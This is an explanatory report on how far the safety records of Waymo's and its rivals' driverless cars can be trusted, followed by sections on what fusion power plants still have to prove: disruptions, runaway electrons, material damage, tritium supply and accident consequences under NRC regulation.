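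Waymo's critics were already doubtful. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counted construction zones as the third problem the company had tried and failed to solve quickly.

It happened again in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more did so on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* points out that the last three entered even though Waymo had tightened its limits on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes. None of the eleven entries caused a collision or an injury.

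California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes two events the department cited. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall that covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. At the end of the month, its only fix was still to keep the cars off freeways.

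The filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the June software didn't solve the problem. Waymo expanded its service in August, and its cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, so the software may still have reduced the number of entries per freeway mile. Outsiders can't calculate that rate without the freeway mileage.

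Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is consistent with all of this because the human benchmark still excludes freeways, even in the data through June 2026. Waymo says it has driven only limited miles on freeways and will publish a separate comparison when it has enough. The existing benchmark would also be the wrong standard for freeways, because human drivers crash less often per mile there than on city streets, but at much higher speeds.

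A benchmark that counted only crashes would have missed the eleven autumn entries, even if it covered freeways. A car travelling at speed through a closed lane is a hazard in the sense defined earlier, because it can kill someone if a worker is in its way. Eleven entries without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in four such entries ends in a collision, and that limit is far too high to call them harmless.

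After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. This is good advice for injuries on city streets, where the data favour Waymo. But there are no comparable data for freeway construction zones, so repeated failures there after a repair are better evidence than a crash rate from different roads.

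### School buses, police officers and floods

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update in August 2025. American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash, and stay stopped until they go off. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

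The first known case was on 22 September, soon after the software had reached most of the fleet. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, installed new software between 5 and 17 November, and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But complaints continued. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo, citing 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented and asking whether the company would stop driving while children travel to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations under investigation took place after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

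Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 for a fault that did cause a crash. In May, a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled one of its cars to stop. The car recognised the signal and stopped, but it didn't keep obeying once passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection ahead looked clear, it drove on and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

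On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo also detected a flood on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It identified that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim measure, it restricted driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. In May it also had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

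Keeping cars away from a danger they can't handle is a sensible short-term measure, but it depends on knowing where the danger will be. A company can look up planned roadworks and weather forecasts, but it can't look up where a police officer will step into the road to direct traffic.

### A city without traffic lights

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

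This was a common-cause failure, and years of driving through the occasional dark intersection wouldn't have revealed it. Crash statistics are also a poor guide to such an event, because they don't include a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

Waiting in traffic for remote help may also affect how Waymo's cars are classified. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may be Level 3 rather than Level 4. Waymo maintains that its cars are autonomous and says an independent audit of its remote assistance supports this.

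### What Tesla and Zoox have published

Waymo's rivals also claim to be safer than human drivers, but they have published much less evidence. NHTSA requires companies to report their crashes, but not how far their cars drove or whether a human was supervising. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS found that the other companies did not publish theirs, which made it impossible to calculate their crash rates.

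IIHS counted ten crashes involving Amazon-owned Zoox's cars from 2021 to 2024 that people would normally report to the police. If the cars drove 2 million miles in that time, they had five such crashes per million miles, slightly more than human drivers. If they drove 5 million, they had two per million, about half the human rate. Zoox also recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the centre line near intersections.

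Only Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised robotaxi miles can show how safe its software is without human supervision. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a fleet would have about seven or eight injury crashes over that distance, which is enough to detect a large difference. But it would have only 0.4 serious crashes on average, with a 65% chance of none, so even a perfect record would be almost no evidence about the rate of serious crashes.

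Tesla has also made its crashes hard to study. In 2025 it treated the descriptions in its federal robotaxi crash reports as confidential, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not how. NHTSA opened an investigation one day after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. An investigation is not a finding of fault, and one day of service is far too short to establish a crash rate.

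Harkey thinks the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. The simplest improvement would be to make every company report its driverless miles along with its crashes, broken down by city and type of road. Outsiders could then calculate Zoox's and Tesla's crash rates, as well as Waymo's rate on freeways.

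## After a fusion machine yields net energy, what still has to be proved?

A fusion plant would have to run for most of every year without ruining its wall or magnets or running out of fuel. The experiments that released the most fusion energy lasted a few seconds at most, so they provide almost no evidence that a machine could do this.

### How long the records lasted

| Experiment | Fusion energy | Duration |
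|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility (NIF), April 2025 | 8.6 megajoules | about 100 trillionths of a second |
| Joint European Torus (JET), 2023 | 69 megajoules | about 5 seconds |
| EAST, a tokamak in China, January 2025 | almost none | 1,066 seconds |
| WEST, a tokamak in France, February 2025 | almost none | 1,337 seconds |

The duration given for NIF comes from its 2021 experiment, but its later burns were similarly brief. NIF is the only machine to have passed a gain of one, which it has done repeatedly since December 2022. EAST and WEST held their plasmas for much longer, but they don't use tritium, so they tested heating and control without the neutrons a working plant would produce.

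A plant that ran 80% of the time would operate for about 25 million seconds a year, or 19,000 times as long as WEST's plasma lasted. It would also run at far higher power than JET. ARC, a planned American plant, is meant to produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, which would release JET's 69 megajoules every sixteenth of a second.

To match ARC's fusion power with shots that each release 8.6 megajoules, a laser plant would have to fire 128 times a second, or 11 million times a day. NIF's lasers need hours to cool between full-power shots, and the facility is already wearing out. In *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), its director reports that debris had damaged the final optics, so NIF temporarily cut its maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules, too little to repeat the record shot, which used 2.08. Brunton blames delays in refurbishment funding, but also says that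 debris damaged the optics in new ways. The laboratory says it now understands how this happened and has shown that its solutions work. It planned to refurbish the 32 worst of its 192 beamlines first.

The next machine to pass a gain of one may be SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. In January 2026, the company's marketing chief said it would switch SPARC on in 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *The ‘Power Move’*, 2026). In July, its chief executive said the machine was about 80% complete and gave no new date (Power Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). The company designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that target and still pass one (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026).

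ARC would follow in Virginia in the early 2030s and deliver 400 megawatts to the grid. In a statement about five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says that ARC will work if built as intended, though data from SPARC must still reduce some of the uncertainty. Much of that uncertainty is about disruptions, which Murari, Rossi and colleagues, in *A control oriented strategy of disruption prediction*, call one of the main potential showstoppers for commercial tokamaks.

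### What happens in a disruption

A disruption begins when something makes the plasma unstable, such as excessive density or a fragment of the wall falling into it. The magnetic field lines that normally hold the heat in become tangled and lead out to the wall. The plasma then loses most of its heat in about a thousandth of a second, according to *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques*.

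When the plasma loses its heat, it loses its current too, because a cold plasma conducts electricity much worse than a hot one. In present tokamaks the current dies away over a few to a few hundred milliseconds. As it falls, it induces currents in the metal vessel, much as one coil of a transformer does in the other. The plasma may also drift into the wall and send some of its current through the structure. The machine's magnetic field pushes hard on any metal that carries these currents.

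ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, could experience forces greater than the weight of an Airbus A380. *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques* adds that the heat could be more than ten times the melting threshold of the toughest available materials.

The falling current also creates an electric field inside the plasma, which accelerates the electrons. Most of them soon lose the extra speed in collisions. But collisions slow a fast electron less than a slow one, so above a certain speed an electron gains more energy from the field than it loses. Such an electron, called a runaway electron, keeps accelerating until it is travelling at nearly the speed of light.

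If a runaway electron hits a slow one hard enough, the slow one becomes a runaway too. The number of runaways can grow like an avalanche, until they form a beam carrying millions of amperes. Ordinary plasma particles stop within a thousandth of a millimetre of the wall's surface, but runaway electrons can penetrate several millimetres and heat the material from within.

### Why a small tokamak is a poor guide to a large one

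The avalanche grows at a rate roughly proportional to the electric field, which is proportional to how fast the magnetic flux around the plasma's centre is falling. The total growth over a disruption therefore depends on how much flux the plasma loses, regardless of how quickly, because a slower disruption has a weaker field that lasts longer.

The flux is proportional to the plasma current, so each extra megaampere (one million amperes) multiplies the runaways by about the same factor. Arnaud and McDevitt (2024), in *The Impact of Collisionality on the Runaway Electron Avalanche*, give the standard estimate of a tenfold increase for every 0.94 megaamperes. If the plasma loses its whole current of *I* megaamperes, the multiplication is:

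10^(*I*/0.94)

| Machine | Plasma current (megaamperes) | Multiplication of runaway electrons |
|---|---|---|
| A small tokamak | 1 | 12 |
| Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT | 1.5 | 40 |
| JET | 4 | 18,000 |
| SPARC | 8.7 | 2 billion |
| ARC | 12 | 6 trillion |
| ITER | 15 | 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) |

The currents for C-Mod, JET and ITER come from *ARC* (2014), which describes an early version of the plant with only 7.8 megaamperes.

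If a runaway-electron current of 0.01 amperes is present when the plasma current starts to fall, it would grow to about 0.12 amperes in the small tokamak, which is harmless. In ITER, the formula gives far more than the 15 megaamperes available, so the avalanche would stop only once the runaways were carrying much of the plasma's current.

A small machine can also have a good record for a reason that doesn't apply to a large one. Ratynskaia, Hoelzl and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks*, report that disruptions in C-Mod never produced a runaway beam, even though its current reached 2 megaamperes. Operators of today's machines usually need to set up special conditions to produce a large beam, but models suggest that one may be very hard to avoid if ITER has a disruption at full current.

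Small errors in the theory also matter much more at high current. Arnaud and McDevitt note that the ring shape of a tokamak traps some electrons and can slow the avalanche. If this effect raised the current needed for each tenfold increase from 0.94 to 1.22 megaamperes, the multiplication in the small tokamak would fall from 12 to about 7. That would be hard to notice in an experiment, but in ITER the same correction would reduce the multiplication by a factor of nearly 5,000. Neon or argon in the plasma can instead make the avalanche much stronger.

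The formula is good enough for a rough comparison. *Runaway Electron Seed Formation at Reactor-Relevant Temperature* (2020) used a cruder estimate for a plasma of 0.6 megaamperes and found a multiplication of at most seven, where the formula gives about four. For ITER, Ratynskaia and colleagues describe newer simulations in which the plasma loses runaway electrons as it drifts into the wall. This loss cuts the multiplication from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁰, which would still turn 0.01 amperes into a beam of several megaamperes.

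### The damage so far

Runaway electrons have damaged many tokamaks, mostly by accident. At JET, they heated beryllium tiles to about 1,400 °C, which melted the metal and sprayed droplets into the machine. In WEST's early years of operation, about 64 beams of runaway electrons hit one limiter, a part that shields the wall. One of these impacts produced enough radiation to heat a superconducting magnet coil until it stopped superconducting. WEST's predecessor, Tore Supra, had a water leak.

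In C-Mod's worst case, runaway electrons blasted several cubic centimetres of steel, copper, Teflon and fibreglass out of cables that engineers thought the plasma couldn't reach. The machine took several days to return to normal operation. The beam had formed while the plasma was starting up, so C-Mod's record of disruptions without runaways was not evidence that the machine was safe from it.

Most of these machines kept working, but many of the damaged parts had no water running through them. ITER and ARC need cooling channels just behind the surface that faces the plasma, and a runaway electron beam that melts a millimetre or so of tungsten may also overheat the joint between the tungsten and the cooled metal underneath. Ratynskaia and colleagues warn that in ITER "even a handful of such events may not be tolerable", because a water leak could mean long and expensive repairs.

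The damage is also hard to study because few operators want to risk breaking a tokamak for an experiment. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at DIII-D in San Diego ran the first controlled experiments by aiming runaway electron beams at small graphite domes. The strongest impacts blew the top off the graphite. Researchers at WEST did a similar experiment with a tungsten tile in April 2025.

### Making a disruption less harmful

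Operators plan to inject gas or shattered frozen pellets as soon as they expect a disruption. Neon makes the plasma radiate its heat over the whole wall instead of concentrating it in a few places, and hydrogen makes the plasma denser, which slows electrons down before they can run away. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (Votta, Artola and colleagues, 2026) gives two limits for ITER at full current. The current must take 50 to 150 milliseconds to die away, and the beam of runaway electrons must stay below 150,000 amperes, although the second limit depends on how the beam hits the wall.

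Votta and colleagues' simulations could avoid a large beam of runaway electrons in a full-current hydrogen plasma, but usually not in one with deuterium and tritium. Decaying tritium emits electrons, some of them fast enough to run away, and gamma rays from the radioactive wall knock others loose. Avoiding a large beam would require a starting runaway current comparable to that of a single electron. Hydrogen tests don't have these two sources of runaways, so even years of successful tests couldn't show that the method works with the fuel ITER is meant to burn. Votta and colleagues found one deuterium-tritium case with tolerable runaway currents, which they call "theoretically viable".

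ITER's staff plan to deal with this in stages. They will first operate with a temporary wall that has no water cooling, and raise the plasma current step by step towards 15 megaamperes. Later they will spend about a month testing their methods with tritium in the plasma before fusion power operation begins. This order is sensible because early mistakes will damage the cheapest wall. But the divertor, a part at the bottom that removes heat and waste gas, will be water-cooled from the start, and the operators can't guarantee that every beam will go upwards and miss it.

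The newest simulations of ARC show how one remedy can interfere with another. In *Effect of scrape-off losses and current flattening on runaway electron dynamics*, Weeks, Pusztai and colleagues (2026) simulated injecting 1,024 combinations of deuterium and neon under each of four sets of assumptions. Without losses to the wall, almost none kept the runaway current below 150,000 amperes. When they let the plasma drift into the wall and its current spread outwards early in the disruption, some amounts of gas that engineers could realistically inject kept the current below that level. But protecting the wall from heat took more gas than was best for stopping runaways. Their model probably overestimates the heat, so the conflict may be smaller than it suggests.

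If a beam of runaway electrons forms anyway, operators can inject hydrogen into it and then let an instability scatter the electrons over a large area. *The Physics and Operational Limits of Runaway Electron Mitigation* (2026) reports that this worked on five tokamaks, and at JET a successful attempt left barely measurable heat on the wall. But the method fails if there is too much gas, and the gas already injected to prevent a beam may push ITER over that limit.

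SPARC has another option, a coil powered by the disruption that distorts the magnetic field so that runaway electrons escape before they multiply. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2024) planned to use the coil in the first campaign, but by June 2026 the company hadn't decided how to deploy it, according to Tinguely (2026). Between one and four of SPARC's six gas injectors will be available in the first campaign.

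### How many disruptions could a plant survive?

In some years of the early 1990s, more than a fifth of experiments at JET ended in a disruption. By 2005 to 2007, the share had fallen to about 6%. If each experiment lasted 20 seconds, that was still about one disruption for every 330 seconds of plasma.

The goal is for ARC to have no disruptions, but Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues (2026), in *ARC disruption physics and strategy*, set a more practical target. The plant should withstand one mitigated disruption a day and restart within tens of seconds, without interrupting its power output. On the assumption above, ARC would have to disrupt about 260 times less often per second of plasma than JET did. This comparison overstates the improvement needed, because researchers at JET deliberately explored conditions near the limits of stability, while a plant would stay in one well-tested state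 for as long as it could.

Disruptions that the system fails to mitigate have to be "rare", and Sweeney and colleagues leave that term to be defined by experience with SPARC. They predict that the loads from disruptions in ARC will be within a factor of two of those in SPARC, so SPARC should be a good test of heat and forces. It will be a weaker test of the avalanche because, by the formula above, ARC's current, which is 3.3 megaamperes higher, would multiply runaways about 3,000 times more than SPARC's does.

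### Learning to predict what must not happen

To mitigate a disruption, the control system has to predict it. Most modern predictors are models trained on sensor readings from past experiments, some of which ended in disruptions. The model estimates from new readings how likely a disruption is, and the system raises an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disruptions but raises more false alarms, because warning signs can also appear in plasmas that would not have disrupted.

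*Disruption Bench*, a set of notes on a study that compared disruption predictors, reports that most of them catch about 90% of disruptions. According to the notes, the next generation of machines will need predictors that catch 95% and raise false alarms in no more than 5% of the runs that wouldn't have disrupted.

Even predicting 95% of disruptions may not be enough for a power plant. If ARC had 300 disruptions a year, close to its limit of one a day, a predictor that caught 95% of them would miss 15, and one that caught 90% would miss 30. To miss only one a year, it would have to catch 99.7%.

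False alarms also cause damage. The system responds to each one by injecting gas and ending a healthy plasma, which counts against the plant's allowance of one mitigated disruption a day. Because a plant runs continuously, its false alarms have to be counted over time rather than per run. A predictor with a 5% chance of a false alarm in every ten minutes of operation would shut the plant down about seven times a day.

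Predictors need examples of disruptions, but a large machine can tolerate only a few. MIT's *Disruption Research publication in Journal of Fusion Energy* notes that its own method requires a lot of experimental data from the machine it will run on, and SPARC will have very little at first. The researchers may combine data from existing tokamaks with simulations of SPARC. They also note that a common score for predictors counts performance at thresholds that SPARC would never use because they cause too many false alarms. A high published score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a predictor would work in practice.

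Small tokamaks can provide data on thousands of disruptions, but it's unclear how well the warning signs carry over to a larger machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to start SPARC with detectors based on known physics, such as the limits beyond which a plasma becomes unstable, and to add learned models later. This seems wise, since these detectors don't need hundreds of examples from the same machine. But they can only catch disruptions with causes that their designers included. MIT says work is still under way to better estimate how often SPARC will have disruptions, and how often its detectors will miss them or raise false alarms.

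Testing a disruption predictor is as hard as training it. By the rule of three, it would have to catch about 900 disruptions in a row for engineers to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 300. At one disruption a day, this would take ARC about three years of operation. A plant with only one a month would need 75 years, although its predictor would also have far fewer disruptions to miss.

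### Damage that takes years

Disruptions are obvious when they happen, but other faults build up so slowly that even a perfect hour of full-power fusion would reveal almost nothing about them.

Neutrons knock atoms in the surrounding steel out of position and turn some of them into other elements. They also produce helium, which collects in bubbles and can make the steel brittle. Engineers measure the damage by the average number of times neutrons have displaced each atom. In the steel nearest the plasma of a power plant, this could reach about ten in a year at full power. For ITER, it is no more than about three over the machine's whole life, so ITER could work as planned without its steel ever receiving as much damage as a power plant's would in one year.

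Fission reactors can displace atoms in steel as often as a fusion plant would, but most of their neutrons have much less energy, so they make far less helium per displacement. IFMIF-DONES, a facility under construction near Granada, Spain, is meant to test samples with neutrons closer to those from fusion. Until it or a similar facility has run for several years, estimates of how long a plant's inner wall will last depend heavily on calculation.

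Magnets have a better record, though a short one. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has tested 13 of the main magnets for SPARC, and one of its engineers told Shankland that they were "basically the same thing". This is good evidence that the factory can make them consistently, but weaker evidence about how often magnets fail. If each magnet had a one in five chance of a serious defect that the test would reveal, all 13 would still pass about 5% of the time. The tests also can't show how the magnets will hold up after years of neutron exposure and repeated stress.

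A fault in a single joint can stop a whole machine. In March 2021, poor insulation at a coil's electrical connection failed while engineers were commissioning JT-60SA, a large Japanese and European tokamak. The machine didn't produce its first plasma until October 2023.

A fuel shortage may be the slowest fault to appear. The ARC plant would burn about 49 kilograms of tritium a year if it ran 80% of the time. Tritium is so scarce that the plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the plant would run short of tritium if it lost too many neutrons or too much tritium. Designers add materials such as beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when fast ones hit them.

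Suppose the plant recovered 2% less tritium than it burned. In a run as long as WEST's record, it would burn about 2.6 grams at full power and fall short by about 0.05 grams, which would be very hard to measure. Over a year the shortfall would be about a kilogram, and the plant would eventually have to stop. The missing tritium might be leaking through hot metal or building up in the walls. In JET's 1997 experiments, about a third of the injected tritium was still inside the machine at the end of the campaign. Tritium is also radioactive, so losing it can be a safety problem for other people as well as a fuel problem for the operator.

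### Cracks in pipes that had never been used

ITER's engineers found one slowly developing fault before the machine ran. Its superconducting magnets have to stay extremely cold, so silver-coated panels called thermal shields protect them from heat. Helium flowing through pipes welded to the panels cools them to about −193 °C. A test in November 2021 revealed a leak in a panel delivered in 2020, and in 2022 the engineers traced it to cracks in the pipes. Bending and welding had left the metal under stress, and chlorine residues near the welds had corroded it.

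ITER decided to replace the pipes, about 20 kilometres of them, and had to lift out a section of the vessel it had already installed. The cracks, along with badly shaped joints in the vessel itself, contributed to years of delay. But the repair would have been much harder after assembly, with the shields sealed between the vessel and its magnets, and even harder once neutrons had made the inside of the machine radioactive.

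This failure mode had nothing to do with plasma, so no record for fusion gain could have revealed it. Because the cracks took time to form, a pipe could have passed its factory inspection and leaked a year later. It is reassuring that an ordinary leak test found the problem, but it did so partly because the chlorine cracked the pipes quickly enough. A slower reaction might have stayed hidden until ITER was complete.

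### What a stellarator avoids

A stellarator is also a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnets, but it twists the magnetic field with specially shaped coils instead of a large current in the plasma. With little current to lose, it avoids the worst forces of a disruption and nearly all of the avalanche of runaway electrons. If its plasma carried 10,000 amperes, the avalanche would increase the number of runaway electrons by only about 2%, according to the formula for tokamaks. A stellarator also doesn't need a predictor that detects almost every disruption in advance.

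These are large advantages for a plant that has to run for months. Wendelstein 7-X in Germany, the most advanced stellarator, has held a plasma for eight minutes, though without tritium. The main drawback is that engineers have to build and position coils with complicated shapes very precisely. A stellarator can still lose its plasma if too much material from the wall gets in and radiates the heat away. A stellarator that burned deuterium and tritium would also face the same neutron damage and have to breed its own tritium.

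## How can the public be protected from fusion plants that have no operating record?

Designers and regulators rely mainly on limiting the harm that a fusion plant's worst possible accident could do, because nobody can yet measure how often accidents happen. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 30,000 plant-years without a severe accident to show that one happens less than once in 10,000 plant-years. A hundred plants would take 300 years to build up that record. But if even the worst accident would do little harm to people nearby, its frequency matters much less.

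ITER's designers had adopted this approach by 2001. One safety objective in that year's *Plant Description Document* is to show that accidents inside the plant have limited consequences, so that there may be no technical reason to evacuate the public.

### Why the worst accident might be small

The argument has four premises: a fusion plant has no chain reaction, the fusion reaction stops by itself, little heat remains afterwards, and the plant holds only a limited amount of radioactive material that could escape.

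Physics rules out a chain reaction in a fusion plant, provided the plant contains no uranium or plutonium. A designer could surround the plasma with uranium to use the neutrons that fusion produces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), that this would bring the material under international safeguards.

Fusion also stops by itself within seconds of almost any fault, but stopping can damage the machine. A disruption, for example, may puncture the wall. *Lessons learnt from ITER safety & licensing for DEMO* (Taylor and Cortes, 2013) explains that ITER's analysts generally assume that the wall or divertor has failed in any relevant accident, and don't rely on any component inside the vessel to protect the public. Frequent disruptions would therefore be a much bigger problem for a plant's owner than for its neighbours.

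The argument that leftover heat won't damage a fusion machine is weaker for a power plant than for an experiment. ITER's structure would give off about 10 megawatts just after shutdown, or 2% of its fusion power, and less than one megawatt a day later. If all cooling failed, temperatures would rise very slowly and never get high enough to weaken the structure. A power plant would run for much longer at higher power, so its inner parts might still produce about 10 watts per kilogram after a day, compared with less than one in ITER. Taylor and Cortes think this may be enough heat to make cooling a safety function. The NRC doesn't expect fusion machines to need emergency cooling systems. Both could be right if air and metal can carry the heat away without pumps, but designers would have to show this for each plant.

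Estimates of how much radioactive material a commercial plant would hold have changed the most, rising at least fivefold in three years, before anyone had built one. In 2023, the NRC's staff expected commercial plants to hold less than 100 grams of tritium, according to NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power*. That is less than a day's fuel for ARC, which would burn about 170 grams a day at full power. By 2026, companies were telling the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies, or roughly 500 to 1,000 grams. ITER's maximum is 4,000 grams.

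### What could get out

Most of a plant's radioactivity would be in solid steel, which stays in place in an accident. Tritium is much more mobile. The body absorbs little tritium gas, but it easily absorbs the radioactive water that forms when tritium combines with oxygen.

The plasma also wears the wall into fine dust, which neutrons make radioactive. ITER's safety case assumes up to 1 kilogram of tritium and 1,000 kilograms of dust inside the vessel. In a water-cooled machine, the water slowly corrodes the pipes and carries the resulting particles past the plasma, where they become radioactive too. A leak can release them.

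ITER puts two barriers between this material and the public. The inner barrier is the vacuum vessel and everything connected to it, including 45 ports, hundreds of smaller openings and tens of kilometres of pipes and ducts. The outer barrier is the building, whose ventilation system filters the air and removes tritium.

An explosion could break both barriers at once, which would be a common-cause failure. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen, so if it leaked into a room and ignited, the blast could crack the building's walls and let the tritium escape. Taylor and Cortes recommend limiting the tritium in each fire zone, mixing the air so that gas can't collect, and building walls that can withstand the blast. They don't recommend relying on an absence of sparks, because hydrogen ignites too easily.

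Air or steam inside the vessel could also cause an explosion. Steam reacts with beryllium, the wall material in ITER's design at the time, and produces more hydrogen. Even a small hydrogen explosion could stir up beryllium dust and ignite it. A tungsten wall greatly reduces this problem.

### An accident at a European power plant

Researchers have simulated such accidents for DEMO, a demonstration power plant that Europe plans to build after ITER. *Preliminary accident analysis of the loss of vacuum in vacuum vessel* (Jin and Raskob, 2024) examines a case in which a seal fails and air rushes into the vessel. The plasma disrupts, and the plant loses its outside power for 32 hours.

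In the two milder cases, with holes of 10 and 100 square centimetres, nothing radioactive leaves the building. The vessel starts under vacuum, so air flows in through the hole, and the wall survives the disruption.

In the severe case, DEMO's wall fails too, and helium bursts into the vessel from two of the wall's eight cooling loops, which hold it at about 80 times atmospheric pressure. Relief pipes carry some of the gas into large tanks, but the pressure in the vessel still peaks about 4% above the vessel's limit after 67 seconds. The gas then pushes dust and tritium through the hole into the building, and a little of both gets outside.

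Jin and Raskob start with 2,673 grams of tritium and 1,039 kilograms of tungsten dust in the vessel. About 4.3 grams of the tritium (0.16%) and 195 grams of the dust (0.02%) escape to the environment. The table gives the resulting doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose weighted by health risk. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year.

| Distance from the plant | Dose in the first 7 days (mSv) | Dose including contaminated food (mSv) |
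|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 6.6 | 31 |
| 1 km | 3.9 | 17 |
| 5 km | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 10 km | 0.063 | 0.85 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency advises officials to evacuate or shelter people who would otherwise receive 10 to 50 mSv over four days. The International Atomic Energy Agency's threshold is 100 mSv over seven days. Someone living 500 metres from the plant would receive less than either agency's threshold in the first week. The dose from food is larger, but officials could prevent much of it by banning local produce, without moving anyone. Even so, 31 mSv is above DEMO's design objective of 20 mSv for a rare accident. Jin and Raskob suggest adding a chimney to disperse the release.

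The margin below the lowest evacuation threshold, 10 mSv, is small. Tritium accounts for most of the early dose, so by simple proportion a release about one and a half times as large would raise the dose at 500 metres to that threshold. If all the tritium escaped in the same way, the dose would be several thousand mSv. A plant with 500 to 1,000 grams would have to contain about 99% of it to stay below 10 mSv. The limited amount of tritium therefore does not by itself make evacuation unnecessary, and the public also depends on the building and its filters.

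### Measured and assumed

Few of the numbers behind this result are measurements from a fusion plant. The weather data are hourly records from 1991 at Cadarache, the site of ITER, and the strength of the wall's steel at high temperature comes from tests. The doses in the table are high but not the highest possible, because 5% of weather conditions would give higher ones.

Jin and Raskob calculated the pressures, temperatures and flows with MELCOR, a program developed for fission accidents and later adapted for fusion. They took the amounts of tritium and dust from a list of design assumptions, and say they need more precise values. They used ITER's value for the building's leak rate.

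Some of the simulation's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For instance, it treats all the dust and tritium in the vessel as free to move, although much of it might stick to surfaces. To make the wall fail, Jin and Raskob had to extend the heat of a disruption from one millisecond to 3.7 seconds, the equivalent of 3,700 disruptions hitting the same spot. That seems unlikely, but a single beam of runaway electrons, which the simulation didn't include, might also pierce a cooling channel.

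Other assumptions could be too optimistic. The building's clean-up system removes 99% of the tritium from the air that passes through it. If it removed only 95%, five times as much tritium would get through, the total release would be roughly three and a half times as large, and the first week's dose at 500 metres would exceed 20 mSv. The wall's temperature also has a smaller safety margin than the premise about heat implies. By the end of the power cut it had reached 769 °C, well above the steel's design limit of 550 °C, though below the 1,000 °C at which Jin and Raskob assume it fails.

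Merrill (2008), in *MELCOR 1.8.2 Analyses in Support of ITER's RPrS*, analyzed an ITER accident in which a cooling pipe bursts outside the vessel, the resulting disruption breaks the wall, and the broken pipe becomes a path from the vessel into the building. Merrill found that losing the emergency generators for an hour as well increased the release by less than about 10%.

These assumptions are easier to check than an accident rate. Engineers can measure a building's leak rate and test its filters before any tritium arrives, and inspectors can limit how much tritium the operator keeps on site. But the frequency of accidents still matters. *Nuclear Safety Issues for Fusion Power Plants* (2019) describes a standard that permits a lower public dose for more likely accidents. Jin and Raskob expect their severe case less than once in 10,000 years. If it were more common, a stricter dose limit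 would apply, and nobody has the operating experience to rule out a higher frequency.

### How regulators have decided

In January 2023, the NRC's staff gave its commissioners three options for regulating fusion machines: apply the rules for fission plants, apply the lighter rules for users of radioactive material, or start with the lighter rules and set criteria for moving more dangerous designs to the stricter ones. The commissioners unanimously chose the second option that April, which fusion developers had lobbied for, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines*.

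The same rules already cover everything from portable gauges to large irradiators. The NRC reasoned that the hazards of near-term fusion machines are more like those of this equipment than those of a nuclear power plant. Operators mainly have to confine radioactive material, shield people from radiation and keep track of the tritium.

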